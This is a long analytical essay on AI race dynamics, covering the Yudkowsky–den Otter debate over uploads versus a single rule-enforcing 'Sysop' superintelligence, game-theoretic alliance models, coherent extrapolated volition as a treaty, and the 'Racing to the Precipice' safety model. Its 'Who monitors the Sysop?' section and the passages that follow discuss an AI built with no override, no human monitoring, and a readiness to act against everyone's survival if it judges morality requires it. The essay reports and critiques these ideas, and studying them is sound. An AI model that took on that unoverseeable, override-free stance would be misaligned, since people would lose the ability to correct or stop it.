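This was the basis of Yudkowsky's 0.1% figure for each member of a group of a thousand. In March 2000 he compared it with a chance of about 30% for his own plan of a single rule-enforcing AI. When den Otter asked where the figures came from, Yudkowsky said he had pulled the 30% "out of thin air" and that the 0.1% followed from symmetry.

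Den Otter hoped the new minds would think of some clever solution. Failing that, they might deter each other by threatening mutual destruction, as nuclear powers do, though he admitted this was perhaps not very stable. Yudkowsky replied that it would not work at all, because whoever struck first would have too great an advantage and nothing would restore the balance.

The 0.1% figure depends on the assumption that there must be a single winner. Suppose that the group is certain to beat every rival, and that its thousand members then live in peace with probability q and otherwise fight until one is left. Each member's chance of surviving is q + (1 − q)/1000, which matches Yudkowsky's 30% when q is just under 30%. The argument from symmetry implies that each member has an equal chance in a war, but it doesn't establish how likely the war is.

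In July 1999, Yudkowsky gave an optimistic estimate of 1% for the chance of getting into the first upload group, a step that comes before the question of whether its members could trust one another. He compared this with a pessimistic estimate of 10% for benevolent AI, but did not derive either number.

Den Otter objected that nobody would enter a machine that kills its user nine times out of ten, and that a rational person would look for better odds. Yudkowsky answered that den Otter was offering worse odds, a 1% chance, and suspected that he preferred them because he seemed able to improve them by his own efforts.

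Den Otter called the figure rather pessimistic and thought he could increase it. He told Yudkowsky that AI researchers were themselves helping to set the odds, and that if some of the top names switched sides, enhanced humans could quite easily become the most likely route to superintelligence. This is a reasonable objection to the 1%, since talented researchers could speed up the development of uploading, but it doesn't address the 0.1%. If only one member can win, each researcher who joins the first wave improves the project's chances but also adds another competitor.

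### The alliance puzzle

Economists have found a similar difficulty in ordinary contests, such as wars, elections and patent races. Bloch (2010), in *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*, reviewed models in which two of three rivals can join forces against the third but must then compete with each other if they win. The two usually have no reason to ally unless working together makes them more effective.

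In the simplest version, each contestant has a fixed strength, and the chance of winning is proportional to it. Three equal rivals each have a one-in-three chance. If two of them ally, they win the first round with probability 2/3 and then compete with each other at even odds, so each still has a one-in-three chance of the prize. An alliance can improve its members' chances if strength has increasing returns, so that doubling it more than doubles its weight in the contest. For example, if weight is the square of strength, two allies have a weight of 4 against the rival's 1. They win the first round 80% of the time, so each has a 40% chance of the prize. Skaperdas (1998), in *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, found that two players will ally against a third if and only if the contest has increasing returns of this kind.

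Allies can do much worse when everyone chooses how hard to try. The following calculation is an illustration, though its results for allies who fight and for allies who share match the formulas in *Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013). Three equally able rivals compete for a prize of 1 in a lottery contest, where each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Each unit of effort costs 1, win or lose. The allies' efforts add up, any second fight follows the same rules, and each person wants the highest expected winnings after costs.

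If all three compete alone, each exerts effort of 2/9 and wins a third of the time. Each one's expected payoff is 1/3 − 2/9 = 1/9, or about 0.111.

If two of them ally and win, they then fight each other for the prize. Each would spend 1/4 for an even chance in that second fight, so reaching it is worth only 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 to each ally. The outsider is still competing for the full prize, so in equilibrium it spends 0.16 while the allies together spend 0.04, and the alliance wins only 20% of the time. Each ally expects 0.2 × 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.03, about a quarter of what each would get by competing alone.

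If the allies can bind themselves to an equal split, victory is worth 1/2 to each. They now spend 1/9 between them against the outsider's 2/9 and win a third of the time, so each expects 1/6 − 1/18 = 1/9. This is no better than competing alone, because each ally gets only half the benefit of its own extra effort. They come out slightly ahead only if they also set their efforts jointly. They then act as a single contestant, spend 1/4 between them and win half the time, so each expects 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8.

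| Arrangement | Each ally expects | Outsider expects |
|---|---|---|
| All three compete alone | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Two ally, then fight over the prize | 0.030 | 0.640 |
| Two ally and bind themselves to split it | 0.111 | 0.444 |
| Two ally, split it and fix their efforts jointly | 0.125 | 0.250 |

The outsider gains from all of these alliances. Den Otter's group, with its free-for-all after the upload, was closest to the second row, which is the worst for an alliance's members. If all three formed a coalition and could bind themselves to a split, each would get 0.333, because nobody would have to spend anything on beating the others. Without a binding split, they would fight over the prize as before and expect 0.111 each.

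The puzzle remains when the rivals are unequal. Esteban and Sákovics (2002), in *Olson vs. Coase*, let the three differ in strength and made each further unit of effort more burdensome than the last. They found no case in which both allies gained, and the outsider again always gained. When the players were equally strong and two of them partly liked each other's preferred outcome, those two still gained nothing by allying unless they agreed completely. A shared enthusiasm for transhumanism would therefore not have been enough to make an alliance worthwhile in this model, where allies cannot make binding agreements.

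Complementary skills are a better reason to join. A brain surgeon and a computer builder can do things together that neither could do alone, however hard each worked. *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests* (Konishi and Pan, 2021) models this with a parameter that runs from 0, where efforts simply add up, towards 1, where they depend heavily on each other. When two allies who will fight afterwards face one rival, each ally's payoff is 0.03 at 0 and about 0.139 at 3/4. At 3/4, two equal efforts achieve eight times as much together as their plain sum, while the alliance breaks even at about five times. Allies who can bind themselves to a split gain from any complementarity at all.

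Den Otter has a good reply to this puzzle, which is that most members of his project could not have competed alone. For someone whose chance alone is close to zero, even a 0.03 chance is an improvement.

*The alliance formation puzzle and capacity constraints* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2009) found that limited money can also make an alliance worthwhile. In the version Bloch describes, the highest bidder wins and everyone pays their bid. Suppose a rich contestant can spend 0.3 on a prize worth 1, and two poorer ones can spend 0.2 each. If the poorer two compete separately, each expects to gain nothing. If they pool their bids, they can beat the rich one, and their small budgets then limit how much they can waste fighting each other for the prize, so each expects to gain 0.15. This resembles a group of transhumanists with modest savings facing a wealthy laboratory. But the members' budgets must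 still be small when they fight each other, and superintelligent members might have far greater resources by then.

A shared danger raises the gains from an alliance only if the partners are less dangerous to each other than the outsider is. Suppose that every loser in the lottery contest suffers a further loss of 1. Competing alone is then worth −0.778 to each rival. Two allies who make a binding agreement to split the prize and spare each other can expect −0.541 each, which is clearly better. If they will instead fight a second round in which the loser suffers the same harm, each can expect −0.94, which is worse than staying alone. Den Otter regarded every other superintelligence as a threat, so the danger from AI gave him a good reason to join only if he also believed that the members would make peace with one another.

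Real people do not behave quite as these models predict. Ke and colleagues had students in Munich play the lottery contest for points exchangeable for money. In some sessions the winning allies shared the prize equally, and in others they had to fight over it. Theory predicts that allies who expect a fight will put in about a third as much effort against the outsider as allies who expect to share. The students put in nearly the same amount in both cases, and far more than predicted. This is encouraging for a project whose members expect conflict among themselves later. In Niou and Zeigler's model, from *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, rivalry within an alliance makes members commit more resources and free-ride less.

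Students who had won together did not fight each other noticeably less hard than strangers did. In the later rounds, former allies who fought over the prize spent 76% of its value on the fight, while pairs of strangers spent 80%. The researchers found no significant difference.

In *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (2013), the same three economists, Ke, Konrad and Morath, then let winning allies choose between splitting the prize and fighting over it. An equal split was worth 225 points to each ally, while a fight was worth 112.5 on average after the cost of effort. Fights became more likely when the peaceful split was unequal or when one ally had contributed more to the joint victory. An upload project would have been prone to both problems, with some members providing most of the money and others most of the skill. In some sessions, the allies also had to make a non-binding announcement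 in advance about whether they intended to share peacefully. Most said they would share, but these announcements did not make a peaceful split more likely.

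## Yudkowsky's alternative: one enforcing mind and an agreed goal

Den Otter's plan left its members to fight or make peace after they had uploaded. In March 2000 Yudkowsky reopened their discussion and proposed to settle the matter in advance. He wanted to build a single superintelligence, the Sysop (short for "system operator"), which would give everyone the chance to upload and improve themselves, and would stop them from harming one another.

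Yudkowsky and den Otter agreed that nobody could force a sufficiently advanced mind to obey. Yudkowsky hoped that such a mind would keep following its original instructions if it had no reason to do anything else, a property he called "momentum". To keep the peace, the Sysop would have to stay more intelligent than the people in its care. It would also need either overwhelming physical defences or a system in which people could act on the outside world only through its software, as a program reaches the disk only through the operating system. He doubted that this would feel like a restriction, since people could still pursue any goal that did not conflict with the Sysop's own.

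### A treaty for selfish people

Yudkowsky told den Otter that he was not trying to talk him out of being selfish. He thought a selfish person and an altruist should do the same thing, and he argued this from the point of view of a member of den Otter's group.

If a thousand uploads fought the war that Yudkowsky expected, one of them would end up with everything. He suggested to den Otter that having the whole solar system would not be a thousand times as much fun as having a thousandth of it, so the members would do better to sign a peace treaty and take equal shares.

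Suppose a member's utility is the square root of its share of the solar system, so that the whole solar system is worth 1. A guaranteed thousandth is then worth √0.001, or about 0.0316. A one-in-a-thousand chance of everything is worth 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, about 1/32 as much. With linear utility, both are worth 0.001, and a member would have no reason to prefer the treaty unless the war destroyed something.

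Yudkowsky thought the members could not safely rely on a human judge or a committee to enforce the treaty. When a list member called sayke asked about enforcing it personally, Yudkowsky answered that neither he nor den Otter would trust such a volunteer. The members would therefore have to build a Sysop, a machine that kept them apart and divided the resources. Yudkowsky concluded that they would arrive at his plan anyway, after a delay in which a rival might attack their laboratory or a truck might hit den Otter.

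This is a good argument for a treaty among the thousand, but a weaker one for the Sysop Yudkowsky wanted, which was to serve all of humanity, then about six billion people. On the square-root measure, a guaranteed six-billionth share is worth 0.000013. A selfish member who was sure of a place in the group would do about 77 times better by fighting the other 999 for everything, and better still by joining them in a Sysop that left out everyone else.

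Yudkowsky's own figures have the same problem. He put the chance of getting 10⁴⁷ particles to compute with under the Sysop at 10% to 70%, and the chance of getting 10⁵⁶ by uploading at 0.1% at most. On the square-root measure, a 30% chance of the smaller amount is worth about a hundredth as much as a 0.1% chance of the larger.

The comparison favours the Sysop only if extra resources hardly matter once a person has enough to live on. Both men seem to have believed this. By late March den Otter was saying he cared more about survival than greed, and Yudkowsky agreed that the gains from greed were too small to count. If survival is nearly all that matters, a 30% chance of it is 300 times as good as a 0.1% chance, however small the share of resources that comes with it.

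Yudkowsky also asked den Otter to choose between a certain six-billionth of the solar system and a one-in-six-billion chance of getting all of it. Den Otter took the certain share. So he accepted the principle but disputed the odds, because nobody could promise that the Sysop would work.

Yudkowsky did defend the range around his 30%, arguing that an estimate below 10% would require definite knowledge of how advanced minds acquire goals, which nobody had. But ignorance is a poor reason to set a minimum, and the same reasoning would have stopped him from putting the chance of peace among uploads near zero. By 26 March he had softened on that point, allowing a 20% to 40% chance that minds of equal power, once they existed, could deter each other by threatening retaliation. He did not think they could get that far, because the first person able to rewrite his own code would see the need to build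 a Sysop before anyone else did.

### "Who monitors the Sysop?"

Den Otter told Yudkowsky on 13 March that a mind descended from a human design might have a flaw that eventually turned it into almost anything, and that the people inside it would be too weak to stop it. He compared the plan to a government fitting everyone with a chip to correct bad behaviour, and guessed that most people on the list would be unhappy about that.

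Yudkowsky replied that governments go wrong because evolution made humans corruptible, and that an AI would have no such history. He had considered giving the programmers an override, but thought the anxiety it would cause was worse than the danger of doing without one. So nobody would monitor the Sysop. Its builders would have to get it right the first time, by which he meant that it should tolerate flaws rather than have none.

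He also thought that if the Sysop did not turn on people in the first few hours, they would be safe forever, because by then it would have finished reasoning about its basic goals. Den Otter answered that a few hours are nothing compared with billions of years, and that the longer something exists, the more chances it has to go wrong.

Either could be right, depending on how the risk changes. A risk of 1% in the first year that halves every year adds up to less than 2% over all time. A risk that stays at 1% a year leaves only a 37% chance of getting through the first century.

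Den Otter suggested building three to ten Sysops and carrying out only the commands that a majority approved, as the Space Shuttle's computers did. If each of three machines has a 10% chance of going wrong and they fail independently, the chance that at least two go wrong is 2.8%. But Yudkowsky objected that machines with the same design would share its faults. If such a fault is what makes them go wrong, all three fail together, and the chance of a bad majority is still 10%. He preferred to put the duplicate parts inside a single mind. His objection is weaker if rival teams design the machines separately, a possibility neither of them discussed.

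Den Otter's other compromise was a temporary Sysop. It would upload everyone, boost some minds and hold others back until all had reached about the same level, and then shut down or merge with them. This would solve the synchronisation problem, which the upload group could not solve by itself. But the treaty would end with the Sysop, and the minds, now roughly equal, would again have to keep the peace on their own. If the Sysop has a 30% chance of working and the peace that follows has a 30% chance of lasting, a member's chance of survival is about 9%, compared with 30% under a permanent Sysop. Den Otter supported even a temporary Sysop only as a last resort.

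Yudkowsky had himself considered a pause in which the AI would stop improving, upload humanity, give everyone a couple of thousand subjective millennia to enjoy, and then resume improving. He doubted that a real AI would agree to stop, because it could not be sure that stopping was right and would reason that a little more intelligence would settle the question.

### When a rival's success counts as one's own

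If a single mind will enforce the rules, rivals still have a reason to race to build it first. Yudkowsky (2000) had already tried to remove that reason in *The Singularitarian Principles*. He defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable and who works towards it. His principle of Globalism holds that Singularitarians are united by the fact that "your success counts as my success".

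Globalism restricts the outcome a person works for but not the person's motives. Yudkowsky, who revised the text in 2001, wrote that Singularitarians could be "in it for the godhood" as long as they believed that godhood was also open to everyone else. They could even believe that the first group to develop AI would control the universe, provided they were willing to let a fellow Singularitarian be first. He compared this to libertarianism, which a person can support for entirely selfish reasons but only by supporting liberty for everyone.

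The rule excludes anyone who wants a private Singularity. Yudkowsky calls a person who expects the first upload to leave the rest of humanity "out in the cold", and who wants to be that upload, a posthumanist, not a Singularitarian. Den Otter, who did not count Yudkowsky's success as his own, would not have qualified either.

This does make rivals less threatening. Suppose three teams each have an independent 20% chance of success. Someone who would be satisfied only by his own team's success has a 20% chance of getting what he wants, and sees the other two teams as competitors. If any team's success would satisfy him, his chance rises to 49%, and he would welcome a fourth team.

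It also invites free riding, because a person who is equally happy with anyone's success can leave the work to others. Yudkowsky partly addressed this with his principle of Independence, under which each Singularitarian should treat the Singularity as a personal goal and pursue it even if all the others died. In his example, Alice gives a million dollars to Bob, who has a plan, and Bob hires Carol, who has the skill to write an AI. None of them owes the others gratitude or obedience, because each is using the others to reach their own goal. He admitted that it remained to be seen how well this would work in practice. There was also no way to check a member's sincerity, and a person who secretly wanted a private Singularity would gain by professing the opposite.

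Under the principle of Nonsuppression, members were not to hold back each other's technologies. Yudkowsky had something to lose by this, because he favoured AI and expected nanotechnology to lead to a short global war. He still opposed attempts to ban or delay nanotechnology.

Part of his reasoning was a prisoner's dilemma. For every person who loves one technology and believes that another will destroy the world, he wrote, there is probably someone who believes the reverse. If they sabotage each other, less far-sighted organisations will get there first. The following chances of finishing first are invented, but they have the structure he described:

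| | AI camp | Nanotechnology camp | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither camp sabotages the other | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Only the AI camp does | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Only the nanotechnology camp does | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Both do | 15% | 15% | 70% |

Sabotage raises a camp's own chance from 30% to 40% if the other camp holds back, and from 10% to 15% if the other camp also sabotages. But if both do it, each has a 15% chance instead of the 30% it would have if neither did. Yudkowsky allowed members to oppose any project that deliberately moved against them, so the rule is easier to keep because breaking it risks retaliation.

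The argument fails if a camp fears the other's technology more than it fears the outsiders. Suppose the AI camp values its own success at 1, a victory for nanotechnology at −9 and a victory for outsiders at 0. Mutual restraint is then worth 0.3 − 2.7 = −2.4 to it, and mutual sabotage is worth 0.15 − 1.35 = −1.2, so it should prefer mutual sabotage. Yudkowsky therefore needed his other reasons, among them that a ban in the Western democracies would leave the technology to rogue states and terrorists, and that a law against nanotechnology would soon become a law against AI.

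### An agreed goal as a treaty

Under globalism, people should welcome a rival's success, but the position doesn't specify what the rival's machine will do. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested an aim that every project could share. He proposed that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agree.

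He illustrated the idea with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a helper who knew this would see that Fred really wants box B. The AI would do something similar for everyone alive, on much harder questions, and people could use the result to replace the AI's original design with a better one.

The proposal works as a treaty between rivals by making it less important who wins. Suppose that two careful teams each have a 45% chance of winning, with a 10% chance of disaster. If one team hurries, its chance rises to 55%, its rival's falls to 30% and the chance of disaster rises to 15%. For a team that values its own victory at 100 and its rival's at 0, hurrying raises the expected value from 45 to 55. But if both teams would build the same AI, and each values that result at 80 whoever builds it, hurrying lowers the expected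 value from 0.9 × 80 = 72 to 0.85 × 80 = 68.

One of Yudkowsky's aims for the design was to avoid giving people alive today a motive to fight over it. He imagined an objector called Dennis, who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Yudkowsky asked what a third party would advise him to do about Dennis if Yudkowsky deleted the adviser's own name from any advice before reading it. A selfish adviser who cannot ask for the world himself would want Yudkowsky to ignore all such requests.

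He then imagined al-Qaeda programmers skilled enough to build a superintelligence and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask themselves what they would advise an atheist American Jew who was building one. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be useless, because he would refuse. The best advice he might accept is to distrust his present opinions, to work out what he would think if he knew more, and to include the whole world, since he would never agree to include only Islam. The programmers should then follow the advice they would give their enemy. Yudkowsky said he had chosen his own design in the same way.

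The story assumes a good deal about the terrorists, who must doubt their own wisdom and expect that Muslims, or everyone, would come to share their faith after enough thought. Yudkowsky set aside projects that were run by people like Dennis or lacked this kind of caution, and asked whether the rest would have anything to fight over, but he didn't know the answer. He was aware of at most one project that met this standard, so nobody had tested the idea on two.

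A shared aim also doesn't make teams competent. Yudkowsky expected that most teams, whatever their politics, would lose control of their machine, and that it would cover the solar system with something worthless, such as tiny smiling faces. A team that believes it alone can avoid this still has a strong reason to finish first, even if all its rivals mean well.

Under Bostrom's later common good principle, superintelligence should be for the benefit of all humanity. Like Yudkowsky's design, this principle faces the objection that a team working in secret has little reason to include its rivals. Including them is a compromise, and people compromise to win help or avoid a fight. Rivals who do not know the project exists can neither help nor fight it. Each team would like the others to follow the principle while it does not, which is the prisoner's dilemma again.

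The temptation would be even greater between hostile states. Tomasik (2013) considers AI projects run by governments in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*. He thought the proposal had less hope of success in a cold war and imagined the reaction: "What? You want to include the evil Chinese in your CEV??" He added that an ideal version might eventually count Chinese values even if it started with Americans alone, because the Americans would become more enlightened. If so, leaving people out would do little lasting harm. But rivals would have to take this on trust, and a hurried project might use a cruder method that never corrected the omission.

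A public promise to build the agreed AI is also very hard to verify. Two programs could be identical except for the list of people whose wishes count, and a team could change that list on the last day. Inspectors could not check the machine's conclusions against an agreed answer, because the machine is meant to find an answer that nobody knows yet. Yudkowsky admitted that the programmers' choice of starting point might hugely influence the result. He considered appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and give a single yes or no, but rivals would then have to agree on the judge.

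### Is the contest really all or nothing?

The case for the Sysop assumes that superintelligences will soon have something to fight over. In November 1999 Charlie Stross, another member of the list, interrupted the argument between Yudkowsky and den Otter to ask, "Where's this paranoia coming from?" He wrote that if common estimates of the brain's computing needs were right, there would be plenty of computing material for everyone until the new minds had grown enormously. Turning the whole solar system into a computer would take a long time, so many years might pass between the first upload and any competition that affected ordinary people.

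Stross also pointed out that nobody knew how the brain stores long-term memory. If each nerve cell does a lot of computing internally, the brain might be ten or twelve orders of magnitude more complex than people on the list assumed. A superintelligence would then be that much less superior to a human, and its lead would be less alarming.

Den Otter pointed out the following March that his fear of other minds did not depend on scarcity. Stross's argument therefore removes greed as a motive, but not fear. It is still useful to a coalition, because years of plenty would give rivals time to negotiate. They would lose that chance if the leader could make its position unassailable before the shortage began.

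In *Total Tech Wars* (2008), part of a long debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that belief in an all-or-nothing contest can produce one: "a total war exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". Any new technology makes some people richer than others, so anyone can describe it as a race. If one side believes the other is committed to total victory, it will refuse to share or trade, and the other side must then do the same.

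Hanson thought people were too ready to see technology in this way. He wrote that governments had pursued wasteful projects because they overestimated both the advantage of being first and the harm of letting others lead. Most competition takes place under peace and property rights, where winners rarely use their gains to hurt the losers. He conceded that brain emulation might bring one group a sudden fortune if the last breakthrough in modelling the brain came when computers were already very cheap. If computers were still expensive then, emulated workers would replace human ones gradually as prices fell.

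Yudkowsky answered that the outcome depends on the technology as well as on beliefs about it, and he distinguished three cases. If progress is smooth, nobody can take everything, even if all sides keep their discoveries secret. If it is steeper, a leader will pull ahead if it keeps its discoveries secret but not if it shares them. If progress has sudden cliffs, a single discovery can let its owner take over the world, however much everyone shared beforehand. A member could also win by withdrawing from the sharing agreement, or by hoarding advantages while still reading what the others published.

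He thought beliefs decide the result only in the steep case, which is a stag hunt because sharing is safe if the others also share. He put nanotechnology in this category and AI among the cliffs, where sharing protects nobody. He had made a similar point about uploads a few days earlier. A leader could publish its methods and let everyone join in, but it would have to trust that no partner was "holding back a trick" that made that partner's uploads ten times faster.

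Hanson replied that a claim so far outside past experience needed a very good argument, and that he had not yet seen one. The burden of proof seems to lie with Yudkowsky, but a coalition has to plan for the possibility that he is right. Hanson's warning matters most where Yudkowsky's landscape is uncertain, because rivals who wrongly believe they are near a cliff will abandon an agreement that would have held.

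### One joint system or several compatible ones

If no single machine takes over, the world may contain several superintelligences with different owners. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, examined what rival developers could do about this in advance. The paper starts from the worry that two very capable systems, each faithful to its developer, could still fail to reach a bargain and fight a disastrous war. During the Cuban missile crisis, the American and Soviet governments nearly fought a nuclear war that both wanted to avoid.

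The developers can build separate but compatible systems, for example by agreeing on how the systems will judge whether an offer is fair. Or they can build one joint system, which leaves no second system to bargain with. A joint system resembles a Sysop that the rivals build together. Compatible systems are closer to the independent powers that den Otter preferred, with the rules of peace settled beforehand.

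The analysis treats the choice of a common rule as a game called Bach or Stravinsky, after two people who want to go to a concert together but disagree about the composer. With two developers, A and B, and two possible bargaining rules, the payoffs might be:

| | B adopts rule 1 | B adopts rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts rule 1 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A adopts rule 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Once both have adopted the same rule, neither gains by switching, so the agreement needs no inspectors or penalties. Reaching the agreement is the hard part, because both get nothing if each holds out for its favourite rule. In the equilibrium where they choose at random, each picks its own favourite 60% of the time, so they fail to match 52% of the time. Each then has an expected payoff of 1.2, less than the 2 it would have got by agreeing to the other's favourite.

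If one developer moves first, the other will adapt. But in a close race, both may fix their designs before either sees what the other chose. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore thinks developers should agree on a rule early, while they are still unsure which one would favour them. Later, their machines will be able to calculate exactly what each has to gain, which will give them more to dispute.

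On this analysis, an altruist would prefer the joint system because it removes the danger of war between machines, is harder to back out of and ends the race. But it requires two teams to merge and share control, while separate teams need only agree on a standard. The research group knew of no case of rivals merging their projects purely to solve a coordination problem. Partners in joint ventures such as the particle physics laboratory CERN and the airliner Concorde mainly wanted to share costs. The group expects a joint system only if there are few developers, they are not states, and they take the stakes seriously.

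The preference for compatible systems is reasonable if several systems will arrive at about the same time, but it offers much less protection if the first one can prevent the others from ever running. The agreement is self-enforcing only on compatibility, so a developer can keep its promise about bargaining rules and still advance in secret. If it finishes far enough ahead, it will have nobody to bargain with.

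### What Yudkowsky gave up

In March 2000 Yudkowsky believed that a mind above some level of intelligence might see which moral decisions were objectively correct. The Sysop would follow its instructions only if it found no such truth. If it did find one, it would act on that truth instead, even if that required everyone's death. Den Otter, who called objective morality wild speculation, wanted to survive whatever the truth turned out to be, so for him the treaty contained a dangerous exception.

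Yudkowsky came to agree that a powerful mind need not be good. In 2004 he described his teenage view of morality as a huge philosophical blunder, because it had led him to think he only needed to build a powerful self-improving system and let it run. The economist Caplan (2016) reprinted a list of Yudkowsky's later premises, which includes that AIs "are not automatically nice". This change of view made a shared goal more important, since rivals could no longer expect all superintelligences to arrive at the same one.

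He also stopped arguing for speed. *The Singularitarian Principles* stated that humanity's best chance of survival was to create the Singularity as fast as possible, and that suppressing the development of dangerous technologies was suicide. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book that calls the race to superhuman AI a "suicide race", as Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025) reports. On this view, everyone dies no matter who builds the machine, so it no longer matters who wins the race.

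In a debate with other veterans of the Extropians list in January 2026, Yudkowsky treated Friendly AI, the programme that included both the Sysop and the 2004 design, as a failed project. According to Mindplex, his reason was that nobody can inspect the inner workings of today's language models. He still believes that a treaty needs an enforcer, but he now wants governments to fill that role. He favours a global treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that refuse to comply.

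## The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model: how rivalry erodes safety

Den Otter and Yudkowsky argued about the dangers of a race using probabilities they had mostly guessed. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman instead modelled a very simple race in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. They worked out how much care each team would take and how the danger changed with the number of teams, their hostility and their knowledge of each other.

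### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' AIs never run, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

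The maximum capability, µ, determines how much capability matters compared with recklessness. A team can raise its score by at most 1 by dropping all its precautions. That gain is small if µ is 10, but it exceeds any possible difference in capability if µ is 0.1.

A safe success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. At e = 0 the teams do not care who wins, which is what Yudkowsky asked of Singularitarians. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, which is close to den Otter's view. The paper leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

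### How much care the leader can afford

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability. Let Δ be the leader's advantage over the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − Δ, and winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

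So the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would cut its own precautions and win.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can double its safety to 0.4. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, it can take every precaution, because the runner-up would rather let a safe rival win than run the extra risk.

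The average danger depends on how large the lead is likely to be. The following figures are worked examples, since the paper presents its results as formulas and curves. Take two teams with capabilities between 0 and 1. The gap between them has a probability density of 2(1 − Δ), so small gaps are more common than large ones. The leader takes risks only if the gap is smaller than e, and the overall chance of disaster is

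∫₀ᵉ (1 − Δ/e) × 2(1 − Δ) dΔ = e − e²/3.

The paper's general formula reduces to the same expression when n = 2 and µ = 1. The risk is two thirds when enmity is 1, about 0.42 when it is 0.5, and zero when it is 0.

At an enmity of 1, each team wins half the time and the winner's AI avoids disaster a third of the time on average, so each team's expected payoff is 1/6. If both took full precautions, it would be 1/2. But both teams would accept that agreement only before they learn who is ahead. After that, the runner-up knows it will lose under the agreement, and at this level of enmity it gets no payoff from losing, even if the winner's AI is safe.

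### Which teams should merge

Extra teams make a close race more likely. The average lead is µ/(n + 1), so with capabilities between 0 and 1 it is a third for two teams and a sixth for five. The risk of disaster, again worked out from the paper's formula for public information, rises accordingly:

| | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 67% | 42% |
| Five teams | 83% | 67% |

Five bitter rivals can therefore reduce the danger from 83% to about 67% either by merging into two teams or by halving their enmity. If they do both, it falls to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues recommended both. They thought the most useful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage groups to merge, and that groups could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims.

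The calculation treats a merged group as a single team with no internal quarrels that is no more likely than any other team to be good at building AI. In a real race it would matter who merged with whom. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and enmity is 1. The leader is 0.1 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.1. If it merges with the runner-up, the merged team is at least 0.6 ahead of the remaining rival and can raise its safety to 0.6. But if the two weaker teams merge and reach 0.88, the lead shrinks to 0.02, and the chance of disaster rises from 90% to 98%.

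This counts against den Otter's plan for a group of outsiders. An alliance of laggards makes this race safer only if it overtakes the leader by a wide margin. Sharing discoveries may make rivals friendlier, but it has a similar drawback because it may also help the second-place team catch up.

### When it is better not to know

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know less. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all the teams choose the same safety level, s. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount x raises its chance of winning by x/µ, and each extra win is worth es more to it than a rival's win. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and the added risk in those wins lowers its expected payoff by x/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en).

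If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones cut corners and the strong ones can afford to be careful. The equilibrium safety level is c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. The three cases give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | µ = 1, e = 1 | µ = 1, e = 0.5 | µ = 2, e = 1 | µ = 2, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
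| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 33% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 42% | 23% |

In the model, the race is always safest when no group knows how capable any group is, including itself. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought this was also fairly realistic, because groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

Telling teams about their rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk. When µ is 2 and enmity is 1, it raises the risk from 33% to 42%. When µ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, it lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. If teams know only their own capability, only weak teams race dangerously, and a weak team can win only if every team is weak. If teams know everyone's capability, two strong teams will also race dangerously when they are closely matched. As µ rises and capability matters more, the chance that all the teams are weak shrinks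 faster than the chance that the top two are close.

For the same reason, adding teams sometimes lowers the risk when capabilities are private. With µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five, because five teams are less likely to all be weak. When µ is low, extra teams still raise the risk.

In the private case, where teams cannot see how capable the others are, a shared goal may not be enough to keep them safe. With two teams and µ = 1, the formula gives a risk of about a third even when enmity is very close to zero. A moderately capable team would like to be more careful, but it might then lose to a weaker and even less careful one, which would be worse for everybody. If enmity is exactly zero, there is also an equilibrium in which everyone takes full precautions, but any enmity gives the weakest teams an incentive to take fewer.

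Armstrong and colleagues concluded that teams should share information when ability matters little and enmity is low, and otherwise keep it to themselves. They admitted that secrecy could reduce trust and make agreements harder to reach.

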